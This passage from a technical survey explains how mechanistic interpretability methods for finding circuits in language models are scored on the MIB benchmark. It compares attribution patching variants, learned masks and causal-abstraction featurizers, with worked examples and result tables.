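These differences can change which of two curves scores better. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compare two curves for subject-verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The first recovers part of the behaviour even with the smallest circuits, while the second stays at zero until the circuit includes about 1% of the components and then overshoots. The second scores better on CPR (1.01 against 0.94) and slightly better on CMD (0.05 against 0.06), but the first scores better on CRS (0.76 against 0.59). CRS is more useful here for a researcher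 looking for a small circuit, though its cap prevents it from detecting overshoot.

MIB's leaderboard shows a plain average across tasks and models, and a combined score. For the combined score, it first passes each CPR or CMD through a sigmoid, which maps any number into the range 0 to 1. A perfect CMD of 0 becomes 0.50 and the random floor of 0.75 becomes 0.68. Nearly the whole useful range therefore fits into less than 0.2, which makes the combined score much harder to interpret than the individual values.

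### How one method gets CPR 3.20 and CMD 0.04

In MIB's results for IOI on Gemma-2, EAP-IG-inputs, a version of edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, has a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04. Its circuits far outperform the model by CPR but match it almost exactly by CMD.

One curve could not produce both numbers. At every size, *f* is at most 1 + |1 − *f*|, so CPR can exceed 1 by no more than the CMD. A CMD of 0.04 would limit CPR to about 1.04.

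CPR and CMD are computed from different circuits, according to the MIB paper's methods appendix. EAP-IG gives each edge a signed importance score, positive if the edge supports the right answer and negative if it works against it. For CPR, Mueller and colleagues add edges from the highest score down, so harmful edges come last. For CMD, they rank edges by absolute value, so strongly harmful edges are added early, along with strongly helpful ones.

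The circuits for CPR therefore contain the mechanism that promotes the right name without much of what normally counteracts it. If their faithfulness were constant up to *k* = 0.5, it would have to be about 3.9 to give a CPR of 3.20. These circuits are useful for finding the components that promote an answer, but they describe Gemma-2's behaviour poorly. The circuits for CMD describe it well, but they are not the circuits that scored 3.20. Someone who needs one circuit for both purposes would need to compute both scores on the same edges.

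A very high CPR can therefore reflect overshoot as much as success. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the circuits released with *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) on 12 of MIB's model-task pairs and found that the circuits' advantage in CPR came mostly from overshoot. The circuits' CMD averaged about 0.92, which is worse than a random ranking's.

*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), an entry in the MIB competition, reports that selecting edges by absolute value can admit too many harmful edges and lower faithfulness. It proposes filling a fixed share of the circuit with the most positive edges and choosing the rest by absolute value. A better selection rule may therefore improve CMD without changing the importance scores.

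### Other scores for circuits

A logit difference compares only two tokens, so it misses changes in the rest of the prediction. If the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.70 and "John" 0.02, and the circuit gives them 0.35 and 0.01, the ratio between the names is 35 in both cases. The logit difference is therefore the same and faithfulness is 1, although the circuit has moved more than a third of the total probability to other words.

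**KL divergence** compares the full distributions by summing *p* × log(*p*/*q*) over all possible next tokens, where *p* is the full model's probability and *q* is the circuit's. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical, and about 0.27 in this example if the other words keep their relative probabilities. Methods that learn which edges to keep, including the one in MIB's baselines, often use it as a training objective. KL divergence rises whether the circuit is too confident or not confident enough, so it resembles CMD more than CPR. It also includes every change in the prediction, relevant to the task or not, and has no upper limit.

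**Accuracy** is easier to explain but much coarser. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) accepts a circuit if its accuracy on the task is at most a small tolerance below the full model's. If accuracy depends only on which name scores higher, a circuit that reduces GPT-2 Small's logit difference from 3.55 to 0.5 on every prompt still scores 100%, although its faithfulness with swapped names would drop to 0.57. Accuracy is a sensible way to test whether the circuit can do the task, but it gives little information about how closely the circuit follows the model.

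**Completeness**, which Wang and colleagues tested by removing the same heads from the circuit and the model, has a cheaper version. Arora and colleagues ablate the circuit and measure what the rest of the network can do:

completeness = (*m*(*N* without *C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅))

A perfect circuit has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0, so a low completeness score is good, despite the name. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report 1 minus completeness, which they call "kill", and interpret it as a measure of how necessary the circuit is. Completeness is good at revealing when a circuit leaves out backup components. For example, removing all of GPT-2 Small's name-copying heads lowered the logit difference by only 5%, so a circuit containing only those heads would have a completeness of about 0.95 if the empty circuit scores near 0.

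A low completeness score is less conclusive because, as Mueller and colleagues point out, removing only some of the components that contribute to a behaviour can be enough to break it. If two heads are both essential, a circuit that contains only one of them gets a completeness of 0. They argue that measuring true completeness is infeasible without knowing the right circuit in advance. MIB has no completeness score for ordinary language models.

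**Minimality** requires every part of a circuit to make a difference. Wang and colleagues' method checks this head by head, which is impractical for circuits with thousands of edges. MIB covers minimality indirectly, by giving better scores to rankings that produce faithful circuits at smaller sizes. Mueller and colleagues recommend this score for comparing methods, not as an absolute measure, so even an excellent CMD does not mean that every edge in a circuit is needed.

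### Scores for attribution graphs

Attribution graphs, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2025, come with scores that look similar to circuit scores but evaluate something different. A graph explains the model's output on one prompt. To build it, the researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to imitate the model's MLP blocks using sparse features. They then replace those blocks with the transcoder and add error nodes for whatever the features fail to reproduce, so that the substitute model gives the same output as the original on that prompt. The graph's edges show how strongly tokens, features and error nodes influence one another and the output.

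The replacement score is the share of the prompt's influence on the output that passes only through features and not through error nodes. The completeness score is the share of each node's input that comes from features or tokens, averaged across nodes with more weight on influential ones. The best value for both scores is 1, whereas lower is better on the circuit measure that is also called completeness.

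Long chains of features give errors more places to enter, and only the replacement score shows this clearly. If an explanation has three steps and each gets 20% of its input from error nodes, completeness is 0.80 but replacement is 0.8³, or 0.51. In one of Anthropic's examples, a cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 on completeness and 0.61 on replacement. Separate transcoders for each layer scored 0.78 on completeness but only 0.37 on replacement.

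Both scores measure how much of the substitute's computation runs through its features, without any intervention on the original model. A replacement score of 0.61 is therefore not comparable with a faithfulness of 0.61. Wu and Barez note that such substitutes often fail to reconstruct the original activations faithfully. The graphs also hold attention patterns fixed, so they do not explain why a head attends where it does. To check the graphs against the original model, Anthropic's researchers suppressed individual features in that model and measured the effect on later features. The graphs' predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with these effects.

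## Methods for finding circuits and how they score

Methods for finding circuits differ mainly in how they compute the importance scores. Depending on the method, computing these scores for one pair of prompts takes from one run of the model to more than a million.

### Patching every edge

The direct approach is to patch counterfactual values into the base run one edge at a time and measure the average drop in logit difference over many prompt pairs.

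Exact edge patching takes one forward pass per edge for each prompt pair, or 32,491 passes per pair for GPT-2 Small. Llama-3.1 8B, counted the same way, has about 1.6 million edges, so a single pair would take 22 hours at 20 passes a second. Mueller and colleagues left out methods that would have taken more than a week, and they report exact edge patching only for GPT-2 Small and Qwen-2.5.

### Estimating the effects with gradients

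Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces all those runs with an estimate. Nanda proposed the idea in 2023, and Syed, Rager and Conmy applied it to edges. For an edge from component *u* to component *v*,

estimated effect = (*a*(*u*) − *a*′(*u*)) · ∂*m*/∂*a*(*v*)

Here *a*(*u*) is the output of *u* on the base input, *a*′(*u*) is its output on the counterfactual input, and the last term is the gradient of the logit difference *m* with respect to the input of *v*, computed on the base input. For example, if the two outputs differ by 2 units along a direction where each unit adds 0.4 to the logit difference, the estimated effect is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8.

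One forward pass on each prompt gives all the outputs, and one backward pass gives all the gradients. The remaining computation is multiplication, so the number of passes does not grow with the number of edges.

EAP is a first-order estimate, so it assumes the slope at the base input holds all the way to the counterfactual. Suppose the logit difference rises by 3 as an activation goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. If the activation is 2 on the base input and 0 on the counterfactual, exact patching gives an effect of 3, but EAP gives the edge a score of zero because the slope at 2 is zero.

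Integrated gradients (IG) reduce this error by averaging the slope at several points between the two inputs. With *Z* steps,

estimated effect = (*a* − *a*′) · (1/*Z*) Σ ∂*m*/∂*a*, evaluated at *a*′ + (*z*/*Z*)(*a* − *a*′) for *z* = 1, …, *Z*

In the example, five steps put the activation at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The slopes at these points are 3, 3, 0, 0 and 0, which average 1.2, so the estimate is 2.4. This is much closer to 3, and more steps would bring it closer. *EAP-GP* addresses the same problem by replacing the straight line with a path that avoids the flat regions.

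MIB includes two versions of EAP-IG, which differ in what they move along the path:

- EAP-IG-inputs, from *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) by Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, blends the token embeddings of the two prompts and lets the network compute everything else. Each blend gives gradients for all components at once, so the number of passes grows with *Z*. Mueller and colleagues used five steps.
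- EAP-IG-activations, which Marks and colleagues introduced, moves the internal activations themselves, one layer at a time. The number of passes grows with *Z* times the number of layers. Five steps therefore mean about 60 passes for GPT-2 Small and 160 for Llama-3.1 8B.

Both versions differ somewhat from the original integrated gradients method. Arora and colleagues point out that EAP-IG-inputs multiplies the average slope by the total change in the activation, which is accurate only if the activation changes at a steady rate as the inputs blend. EAP-IG-activations treats an internal activation as if it were an input. Unlike the original method, neither version guarantees that the scores add up to the total effect.

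### Scoring whole components, and scoring without counterfactuals

Node attribution patching (NAP) uses the same formula as EAP but takes the gradient with respect to a component's own output, so it produces one score for the output rather than one for each outgoing edge. It requires as much compute as EAP and also has an IG version. MIB runs it on single entries of each output vector.

Information flow routes (IFR), from Ferrando and Voita in 2024, need neither gradients nor interventions. They ask how much each earlier component contributed to the vector that *v* reads. MIB's version is

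importance(*u*, *v*) = max(‖*a*(*v*)‖ − ‖*a*(*u*) − *a*(*v*)‖, 0), divided by the sum of the same quantity over all sources of *v*

where ‖·‖ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. Suppose *v* reads a vector of size 10, and the outputs of three earlier components lie at distances 7, 9 and 12 from it. The numerators are 3, 1 and 0, so the scores are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. A forward pass on the base input is enough. But IFR has no way of knowing which contributions matter for choosing Mary over John. A component that writes a large, constant vector in every sentence gets a high score.

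### Learning which edges to keep

Mask-based methods train the scores for all edges together, whereas the methods so far score edges one at a time. Each edge gets a number α between 0 and 1, and carries α times its normal activation plus (1 − α) times its counterfactual activation. Training adjusts these numbers to keep the model's predictions close to the original ones, usually measured by KL divergence, while a penalty pushes as many of the numbers as possible towards 0.

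The difficulty is to end up with edges that are clearly in or out. Uniform gradient sampling (UGS), which Li and Janson proposed in 2024, learns a probability θ that each edge belongs to the circuit. At every training step, it draws α at random:

- between 0 and 1, with probability *w* = θ(1 − θ)
- exactly 1, with probability θ − *w*/2
- exactly 0, with probability 1 − θ − *w*/2

An undecided edge with θ = 0.5 gets an intermediate value 25% of the time, compared with only 9% for an edge with θ = 0.9. As training settles, the partly masked network behaves increasingly like a real circuit. Edge pruning (Bhaskar et al., 2024) has the same aim. It draws values between −0.1 and 1.1 and clips them to the range 0 to 1, so many land exactly on 0 or 1.

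Memory is the main obstacle for UGS. It puts a mask on every edge, so each head reads its own mixture of inputs instead of the residual stream that all heads in a layer normally share. Training has to keep all these mixtures for the backward pass. An 80 GB GPU could not run UGS on MIB's larger models, even with one example at a time.

Li and Janson also proposed optimal ablation, which replaces a removed component with the fixed vector that does the least damage to the model's predictions. They learn these vectors jointly with the mask. Mueller and colleagues instead trained the vectors first and then used them in EAP. They started each component's vector at its average activation and trained it for up to 1,000 steps. GPT-2 Small has 156 heads and MLP blocks, so this could take up to 156,000 training steps.

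| Method | Main cost |
|---|---|
| IFR | One forward pass per prompt |
| EAP, NAP | Two forward passes and one backward pass per pair |
| EAP-IG-inputs | About 5 passes per pair, forward and backward |
| EAP-IG-activations | About 60 (GPT-2 Small) to 160 (Llama-3.1 8B) |
| UGS, edge pruning | A training run for each task and model, with high memory use for UGS |
| Optimal ablations | Up to 1,000 training steps for each component |
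| Exact edge patching | 32,491 (GPT-2 Small) to 1.6 million (Llama-3.1 8B) passes per pair |

### From scores to a circuit

The simplest selection rule keeps the *n* edges with the highest scores. These edges may not connect, and an edge with no route from the input or to the output has no effect. Hanna and colleagues instead use a greedy search that starts at the logits, repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge that leads into the circuit, and then prunes any component without a parent or a child. Mueller and colleagues found that the simplest rule works well enough for every method except IFR, whose scores add up to 1 at each component and so cannot be compared across components.

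### MIB's baseline results

Eight of MIB's baselines, including the random one, have scores on all 11 pairs of model and task. These are their averages on the public test sets:

| Method | Average CMD (0 is best) | Average CPR (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.07 | 1.56 |
| EAP | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.09 | 1.30 |
| EAP with mean ablation | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| NAP with integrated gradients | 0.32 | 0.89 |
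| NAP | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| IFR | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| Random scores | 0.72 | 0.27 |

Mueller and colleagues report that EAP-IG-inputs ranks first on both CMD and CPR. On CMD, it does better than plain EAP on four model-task pairs, ties on four and does worse on three. Its overall CMD lead depends on IOI in Qwen-2.5, where EAP scores 0.15 and EAP-IG-inputs 0.02; without that pair, EAP would be slightly ahead. The lead on CPR is much clearer, although part of it is overshoot.

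Node circuits score poorly largely because MIB counts all of a node's outgoing edges toward circuit size, including the useless ones. NAP with integrated gradients nevertheless has the highest CPR of any baseline on MCQA in both Gemma-2 (1.71) and Llama-3.1 (1.87). Its CMD on the same task is 0.29 and 0.33 respectively, so these circuits promote the right answer well but reproduce the model's behavior poorly.

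IFR beats random scores on CMD in eight of the 11 pairs, though only narrowly in some. Its best score is 0.22, on arithmetic. On IOI in Llama-3.1 it scores 0.83, which is worse than random.

EAP scores clearly better when it uses counterfactual ablation rather than mean ablation to find circuits. Mueller and colleagues expected this result. MIB also tests every circuit with counterfactual ablation, which favors methods that search under the same conditions. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding and testing circuits, cites earlier evidence that changing the ablation used for scoring can reverse the ranking of methods. MIB's ranking may therefore not hold for researchers who plan to remove components by mean ablation.

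The most expensive methods have scores on only three pairs. Each cell gives CMD, then CPR:

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 Small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | MCQA, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 / 2.30 | 0.49 / 1.21 | 0.36 / 0.85 |
| UGS | 0.03 / 0.97 | 0.03 / 0.98 | 0.20 / 1.17 |
| EAP with optimal ablations | 0.30 / 0.95 | 0.16 / 0.70 | 0.11 / 0.29 |
| EAP | 0.03 / 1.20 | 0.15 / 0.26 | 0.07 / 0.85 |
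| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 / 1.85 | 0.02 / 1.63 | 0.08 / 1.16 |

UGS has a CPR near 1 on IOI because its training rewards circuits that match the model rather than outperform it. Optimal ablations did about as well as mean ablations on CMD, which is disappointing given how much compute they need. EAP has a CPR of 0.26 on IOI in Qwen-2.5, slightly below the random baseline's 0.28, so its estimates can fail badly on a task that EAP-IG-inputs handles well.

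### Why exact patching can lose

Exact patching has the best scores in the table for GPT-2 Small and some of the worst for Qwen-2.5. The Qwen-2.5 result looks odd, since EAP and its variants only approximate what exact patching measures.

Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that they ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow, which makes its averages noisier.

The second is that exact patching measures each edge with all the others intact, whereas a circuit removes most of the network at once. If two edges back each other up, both score 0 and rank at the bottom, so a circuit that omits both loses their whole effect. If the model needs both edges, both score highly, but a circuit with room for only one gains nothing from including it.

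Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, work out when this happens for two edges that enter the same component. Let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the changes that patching each edge makes to the component's input. The joint effect differs from the sum of the separate effects by approximately

Δ₁ᵀ *Q* Δ₂

where *Q* is the matrix of second derivatives of the task metric with respect to that input. The formula holds for small changes. If the metric responds to the input in a straight line, *Q* is zero and separate scores are enough. Otherwise the importance of one edge can depend on the other, and no list of independent scores can express that.

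EAP and exact patching both assume independence, but on IOI in Qwen-2.5, EAP has a CMD of 0.15 and exact patching has 0.49. The assumption alone therefore can't explain the gap, and exact patching's smaller sample is a likely cause. UGS accounts for interactions, but it isn't the best method either. Running EAP on the same small sample as exact patching would show whether sample size explains the gap, but MIB does not include that comparison.

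### The 2025 shared task

Three teams submitted eight methods to the circuit track of BlackboxNLP's competition. Each team built on existing tools and changed a different part of the circuit-finding process.

Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) combined methods into ensembles. Their parallel ensemble averages the scores from EAP and both versions of EAP-IG. The sequential ensemble uses EAP-IG-inputs to give edge pruning a head start:

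1. Take the absolute value of each edge's score and rank the edges within each layer.
2. Convert the ranks into starting probabilities of keeping each edge.
3. Train the mask for 1,000 steps.
4. Put back the signs, which a mask lacks, either by reusing the original ones or by checking whether a larger mask value would help or harm the task.

The hybrid ensemble averages all four sets of scores and has the highest average CPR of the three ensembles, at 1.83, compared with 1.59 for EAP-IG-inputs alone. The team chose the ensemble's training settings separately for each model and task by minimising CMD − CPR. CMD usually varies by a few hundredths and CPR by several tenths, so this objective mostly rewards higher CPR, and therefore also rewards overshoot.

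Nikankin, Arad and colleagues kept the EAP-IG scores but changed how edges are selected. Besides the quota of positive edges described earlier, they propose two other changes. One deals with edges whose scores change sign from sample to sample. Across ten samples, this happened to 9.1% of the edges for IOI in GPT-2 Small and 6.5% for MCQA in Qwen-2.5. They therefore resample the training data ten times and keep an edge only if the 95% confidence interval for its score lies clearly on one side of zero. On the validation sets, this bootstrapping improved CPR on all six task-model pairs but worsened CMD on four, including IOI in Qwen-2.5, where CMD rose from 0.03 to 0.28.

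The other change replaces the greedy search with integer linear programming, which finds the connected set of edges with the highest possible total score for a given size. Its totals were much higher than the greedy search's, but the circuits were hardly more faithful. On the public test sets, the team's best combination for CMD improved four of six pairs, typically in the third decimal place, and made the other two worse. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the scores are the weak point. That fits the problem with independent scores, because finding the set with the highest total doesn't help much if the total is a poor guide to what the edges can do together.

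*IPE* (Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) scores whole paths from the input to the logits. Patching one edge affects every path that runs through it, but the paper's method, isolating path effects, changes only the signal along one path, either by removing it or by substituting its counterfactual value. Even if each head counts as having a single input, GPT-2 Small has nearly 10¹⁷ such paths, so no method can test them all. Substitution did better than removal in GPT-2 Small, but the two did not differ significantly in Qwen-2.5.

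The table compares the entries on the three pairs that every team covered, using the private test sets. Each cell gives CMD, then CPR:

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 Small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | MCQA, Qwen-2.5 | Other pairs covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs (baseline) | 0.03 / 1.89 | 0.02 / 1.73 | 0.08 / 1.15 | All 8 |
| Parallel ensemble | 0.02 / 2.11 | 0.02 / 1.88 | 0.07 / 0.79 | None |
| Sequential ensemble | 0.03 / 2.37 | 0.02 / 1.71 | 0.07 / 1.16 | None |
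| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03 / 2.43 | 0.02 / 1.88 | 0.04 / 1.19 | None |
| Edge selection | 0.02 / 1.89 | 0.01 / 1.71 | 0.08 / 1.04 | 6 |
| Path scoring | 0.02 / 2.24 | 0.57 / 0.35 | 0.54 / 0.45 | None |

The hybrid ensemble has the highest CPR, and also the best CMD on MCQA, though that test set has only 50 examples. On IOI, the CMD scores leave almost no room for improvement because all of them are between 0.01 and 0.03, except for path scoring on Qwen-2.5. Exact patching remains very hard to beat on GPT-2 Small, with a CMD of 0.01 and a CPR of 2.39.

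Edge selection is the only entry with scores on larger models. On IOI in Llama-3.1, it raises CPR from the baseline's 2.04 to 2.39, but on MCQA in the same model its CMD is worse than the baseline's, at 0.45 against 0.14. No team submitted results to compare with the 2025 baselines on either part of ARC in Llama-3.1, the hardest tasks for the largest model. Arad and colleagues conclude that there is no clear winner and that the best method depends on the metric. They did not compare running times.

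Small gaps between published scores should be read with some caution. In the organisers' results tables, the baseline rows match MIB's public test scores, while the teams' rows come from the private sets. Mondorf and colleagues list CMDs of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.05 for EAP-IG-inputs on the private sets, but MIB's own table lists those values under EAP-IG-activations. Reruns can differ by much more. For IOI in Gemma-2, Nikankin and colleagues got a CPR of 5.62 from their EAP-IG baseline, while MIB reports 3.20. Their greedy search may explain some of the difference. A new method should therefore be compared with a baseline run in the same code rather than with a score from another paper.

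### Relevance patching

Relevance patching (RelP) is meant to give better estimates than EAP with about the same amount of compute. Jafari, Eberle and colleagues introduced it in *RelP* (2025), and Arora and colleagues developed it independently at about the same time.

EAP goes wrong when the slope at one point is misleading, and EAP-IG deals with this by averaging many slopes. RelP changes how the slope is computed. It runs the model normally on the base input and then treats certain quantities as constants during the backward pass:

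- the attention pattern, so that a head becomes a fixed weighted sum of what it reads
- the scaling factor in each normalisation step
- the factor by which the activation function in an MLP block scales its input

The modified model produces the same output as the original, but almost everything between input and output is now linear. The score is again the difference in activation multiplied by the gradient, which is now computed on the modified model.

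The one remaining non-linear step is in the MLP blocks of models such as Llama-3.1, which multiply two quantities that each depend on the block's input. If they are 2*x* and 3*x*, the product is 6*x*². At *x* = 1 the product is 6 and the gradient is 12, so multiplying the input by the gradient counts the contribution twice. RelP halves the gradient at each such multiplication. Arora and colleagues prove that the contributions then add up to the output, a guarantee that the usual versions of EAP-IG lose.

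*RelP* measures how closely the scores from RelP and from ordinary attribution patching correlate with exact patching, on 100 IOI prompts in eight models. RelP's scores correlate more closely, particularly for MLP outputs and the residual stream. This shows that RelP estimates single effects well, but not that it finds better circuits, since even exact effects produced poor circuits in Qwen-2.5.

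Arora and colleagues tested the circuits directly, using MIB's tasks on Llama-3.1. These are the CMD scores:

| Method | IOI | Arithmetic | MCQA | ARC Easy | ARC Challenge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| EAP | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.16 |

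The RelP paper describes RelP as the best attribution method on MIB, but on average it only ties with plain EAP. Its one clear win is on ARC Challenge. The reported RelP result is the best of several variants, which gives it a slight advantage. The comparison leaves out CPR and covers only one model, which is not Qwen-2.5, where EAP has the most trouble. Still, RelP does at least as well on average as both versions of EAP-IG here, with a single backward pass.

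### Circuits made of single neurons

Arora and colleagues also used RelP to build circuits from individual neurons instead of whole heads and MLP blocks. RelP makes the biggest difference for these neuron-level circuits.

In MIB, "neuron" means one entry of a component's output vector, while Arora and colleagues use it to mean a hidden unit inside an MLP block, before the block mixes its units to produce the output. Llama-3.1 8B has 14,336 of these hidden units in each of its 32 layers. The activation function acts on each hidden unit separately, which makes training more likely to put meaningful quantities in single hidden units than in single output entries.

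One study compared circuits of hidden units with circuits of output entries on subject-verb agreement, using pairs such as "The parents" and "The parent", where the model should continue with "are" or "is". It found circuits on 300 pairs for each of four sentence types and tested them on 40 others, replacing everything outside the circuit with its average activation. Circuits of hidden units were about 100 times smaller than equally faithful circuits of output entries. When found with integrated gradients, they were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. Using RelP removed that difference, and about 200 hidden units were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The 100-fold difference also appeared in Gemma-2, so MIB's weak node scores, which come from output entries, are not evidence against circuits of hidden units.

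The 200 neurons do not fully explain the behaviour, however. Each comparison removes only one type of unit, so the attention heads keep working and don't count towards the size. The connections are also much less sparse than the neurons. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges, too many to read in a diagram, to get faithfulness above 80%.

The researchers also tried the method on questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?". It picked out 257 neurons. They selected 23 of these by hand and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for producing a capital. Suppressing the Texas group made the model answer with the capital of another state. Suppressing any of the other groups also changed the top answer, except the group for the general concept of a state. Across 50 such questions, turning a single neuron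 up or down could switch the answer from the capital to the state in most cases. The interventions support the labels, but the researchers chose which neurons to label and also removed 12 neurons from their circuits by hand.

### Other results from 2026

*Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) reports CMD and CPR similar to those of EAP and EAP-IG-inputs across four model families, using MIB's prompts for IOI and MCQA. However, its CPR values aren't directly comparable to MIB's. For IOI in GPT-2 Small, it reports a CPR of 0.97 for EAP-IG-inputs, while MIB reports 1.85. Its CMD is 0.03, so the two scores add up to 1, as happens when both come from a single set of circuits whose faithfulness never exceeds 1. MIB uses different circuits for CPR than for CMD, and their faithfulness can exceed 1.

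Vaidyanathan and colleagues address interactions with JuntaLearner, which searches for sets of components that matter together. They ran it once, without tuning, on the same 12 model-task pairs as Matryoshka attribution, using circuits of whole heads and MLP blocks. Its average CMD was 0.24, far better than Matryoshka attribution's 0.92. It also beat exact patching of single components on their circuit recognition score, further evidence that scoring components independently misses something. Matryoshka attribution did better than JuntaLearner on that score because its circuits recover the task at smaller sizes.

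Tan and colleagues try to avoid a new search for each task by training a graph neural network on models whose circuits are known, then using it to score the edges of models outside its training set. So far they have tested it only on small models with built-in circuits, so it has no faithfulness scores on ordinary language models.

### Choosing a method

EAP and RelP are the obvious choices for a first look at a large model because they need only a few passes per prompt pair. EAP-IG-inputs takes about five times as much compute, but it is the safer default for a model that nobody has studied because it avoids failures like EAP's on Qwen-2.5. EAP-IG-activations takes much more compute still, which is hard to justify because it is only sometimes slightly better than EAP-IG-inputs, and its CMD on ARC in Llama-3.1 is far worse.

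Patching every edge exactly makes sense only with enough examples and a model about the size of GPT-2 Small. In larger models, a researcher can rank the edges with EAP-IG-inputs and patch only the top 1,000 exactly, which takes 1,000 passes per pair instead of 1.6 million. This identifies edges that EAP-IG-inputs scored too high, but not backups that it missed. Learned masks are better suited to finding backups, if the model fits in memory.

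The choice of method depends as much on the goal as on the available compute. The hybrid ensemble is the strongest option for a high CPR on the small models where it has results. Adding bootstrapping takes less compute, because it only repeats the attribution ten times. Neither helps much with CMD. EAP-IG-inputs already comes within a few hundredths of a perfect CMD on IOI and arithmetic, so the extra effort is more useful on ARC and MCQA, where scores still have room to improve.

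All the gradient methods in MIB need paired prompts, and *CircuitKIT* says that writing these pairs is the main practical obstacle to studying new tasks. IFR works without pairs but scores poorly. Arora and colleagues also ran RelP without pairs, measuring each neuron's activation against zero instead of its counterfactual value. RelP again needed fewer neurons than integrated gradients, so it is the more promising choice for ordinary text that has no natural counterfactual.

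## Testing whether features carry a causal variable

A circuit shows which components a model uses for a task, but not what information they pass to one another. MIB's second track tests claims about that information, for example that part of a hidden vector stores the position of the right option in a multiple-choice question.

### Causal abstraction

The researcher starts by writing a causal model of the task, a short program with a named variable for each intermediate step. For two-digit addition, Mueller and colleagues use the method taught in school. The program adds the ones digits, sets a carry variable to 1 if the total is 10 or more and to 0 otherwise, and adds the carry to the tens digits.

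The researcher then aligns one variable with some features of a hidden vector, claiming that the features play the same role in the network as the variable does in the program. If they do, changing the features should affect the network's answer in the same way as changing the variable affects the program's. A program that passes this test for all its variables is a causal abstraction of the network. It leaves out nearly all the detail but still predicts the effects of interventions.

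The intervention is a swap between two inputs. In MIB's example, the base input is 17 + 25 and the counterfactual input is 30 + 47.

1. Run the program on the counterfactual input and note the carry. Since 0 + 7 is less than 10, it is 0.
2. Run the program on the base input, but force the carry to 0. The ones digit is still 2 and the tens digit is now 1 + 2 + 0 = 3, so the program outputs 32 instead of 42.
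3. Run the network on the counterfactual input and save the features aligned with the carry.
4. Run the network on the base input, overwrite those features with the saved values and read the answer.

The pair counts as a success if the network also outputs 32. The output would stay at 42 if the features had no effect, and would change to 77 if they carried the whole answer.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of successes over *n* pairs of a base input *b* and a counterfactual input *c*:

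IIA = (1/*n*) Σ [ *H*(*b*; *X* ← *X*(*c*)) = *N*(*b*; Π ← Π(*c*)) ]

Here *H* is the causal model, *X* is its variable, *N* is the network and Π is the set of aligned features. The arrow means "set to the value from the counterfactual run", and the square bracket equals 1 if the two outputs match and 0 otherwise. MIB computes IIA only on pairs where the network gets both inputs right.

### Building and choosing features

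A featurizer converts the hidden vector into new coordinates. The researcher swaps some of these coordinates and converts the result back into a hidden vector. MIB's baselines differ in how they obtain the coordinates and how they choose which ones to swap.

| Method | Coordinates | Which ones to swap |
|---|---|---|
| Full vector | The vector's own entries | All of them |
| DBM | The vector's own entries ("neurons") | A learned mask decides |
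| DBM + PCA | Perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most | A learned mask decides |
| DBM + SAE | Features of a public sparse autoencoder | A learned mask decides |
| DAS | Directions trained for this variable | All the trained directions |

Desiderata-based masking (DBM) gives every feature a mask value between 0 and 1, where 1 means taking the feature's value from the counterfactual run and 0 means keeping the original. Training adjusts the mask, but not the features, to make the network's answers after the swap match the causal model's. A "temperature" that falls during training pushes each mask value towards 0 or 1.

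Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains the features. It learns a matrix *R* whose *k* columns are perpendicular directions of length 1, and swaps only the part of the hidden vector that lies along them:

*h*′ = *h*(*b*) + *R*(*R*ᵀ*h*(*c*) − *R*ᵀ*h*(*b*))

Suppose a hidden vector is (3, 1) on the base input and (1, 5) on the counterfactual, and *R* is the single direction (0.6, 0.8). The projections onto *R* are 2.6 and 4.6, so the swap adds 2 × (0.6, 0.8) to the base vector, which gives (4.2, 2.6). The new vector's projection onto *R* is 4.6, and its component perpendicular to *R* is still 1.8.

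Training minimises the cross-entropy between the network's output after the swap and the causal model's prediction. In the carry example, this raises the probability that the network outputs 32. The network's weights stay frozen.

The researcher sets *k* in advance. Mueller and colleagues use 16 dimensions for the carry and for the position of the correct option, an eighth of the residual stream's dimensions for the attributes of a city, and half of them for the answer letter. Hidden vectors in Llama-3.1 8B have 4,096 entries, so the "feature" for a city's continent is a 512-dimensional subspace. A high score shows that the subspace contains the variable, but a subspace this large is much broader than a single readable concept.

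### Changing one attribute of a city

RAVEL (Huang et al., 2024) tests whether a feature carries one attribute and no others. MIB uses RAVEL's questions about the continent, country and language of cities. For example, a researcher might take a base input about Paris and a counterfactual about Tokyo, then swap the features for the continent.

| The base input asks for | Output if the features carry only the continent | Output if they carry all three attributes | Output if they carry nothing |
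|---|---|---|---|
| Paris's continent | Asia | Asia | Europe |
| Paris's language | French | Japanese | French |

Only the first of the three outcomes is correct in both rows. In MIB, half the base inputs ask about the swapped attribute and half ask about another. Half the counterfactual inputs are questions about a different attribute, and the others are Wikipedia sentences that mention the city. The Wikipedia sentences make a harder test because they don't ask for any attribute, so the features have to carry the continent even when the model doesn't need it to answer a question.

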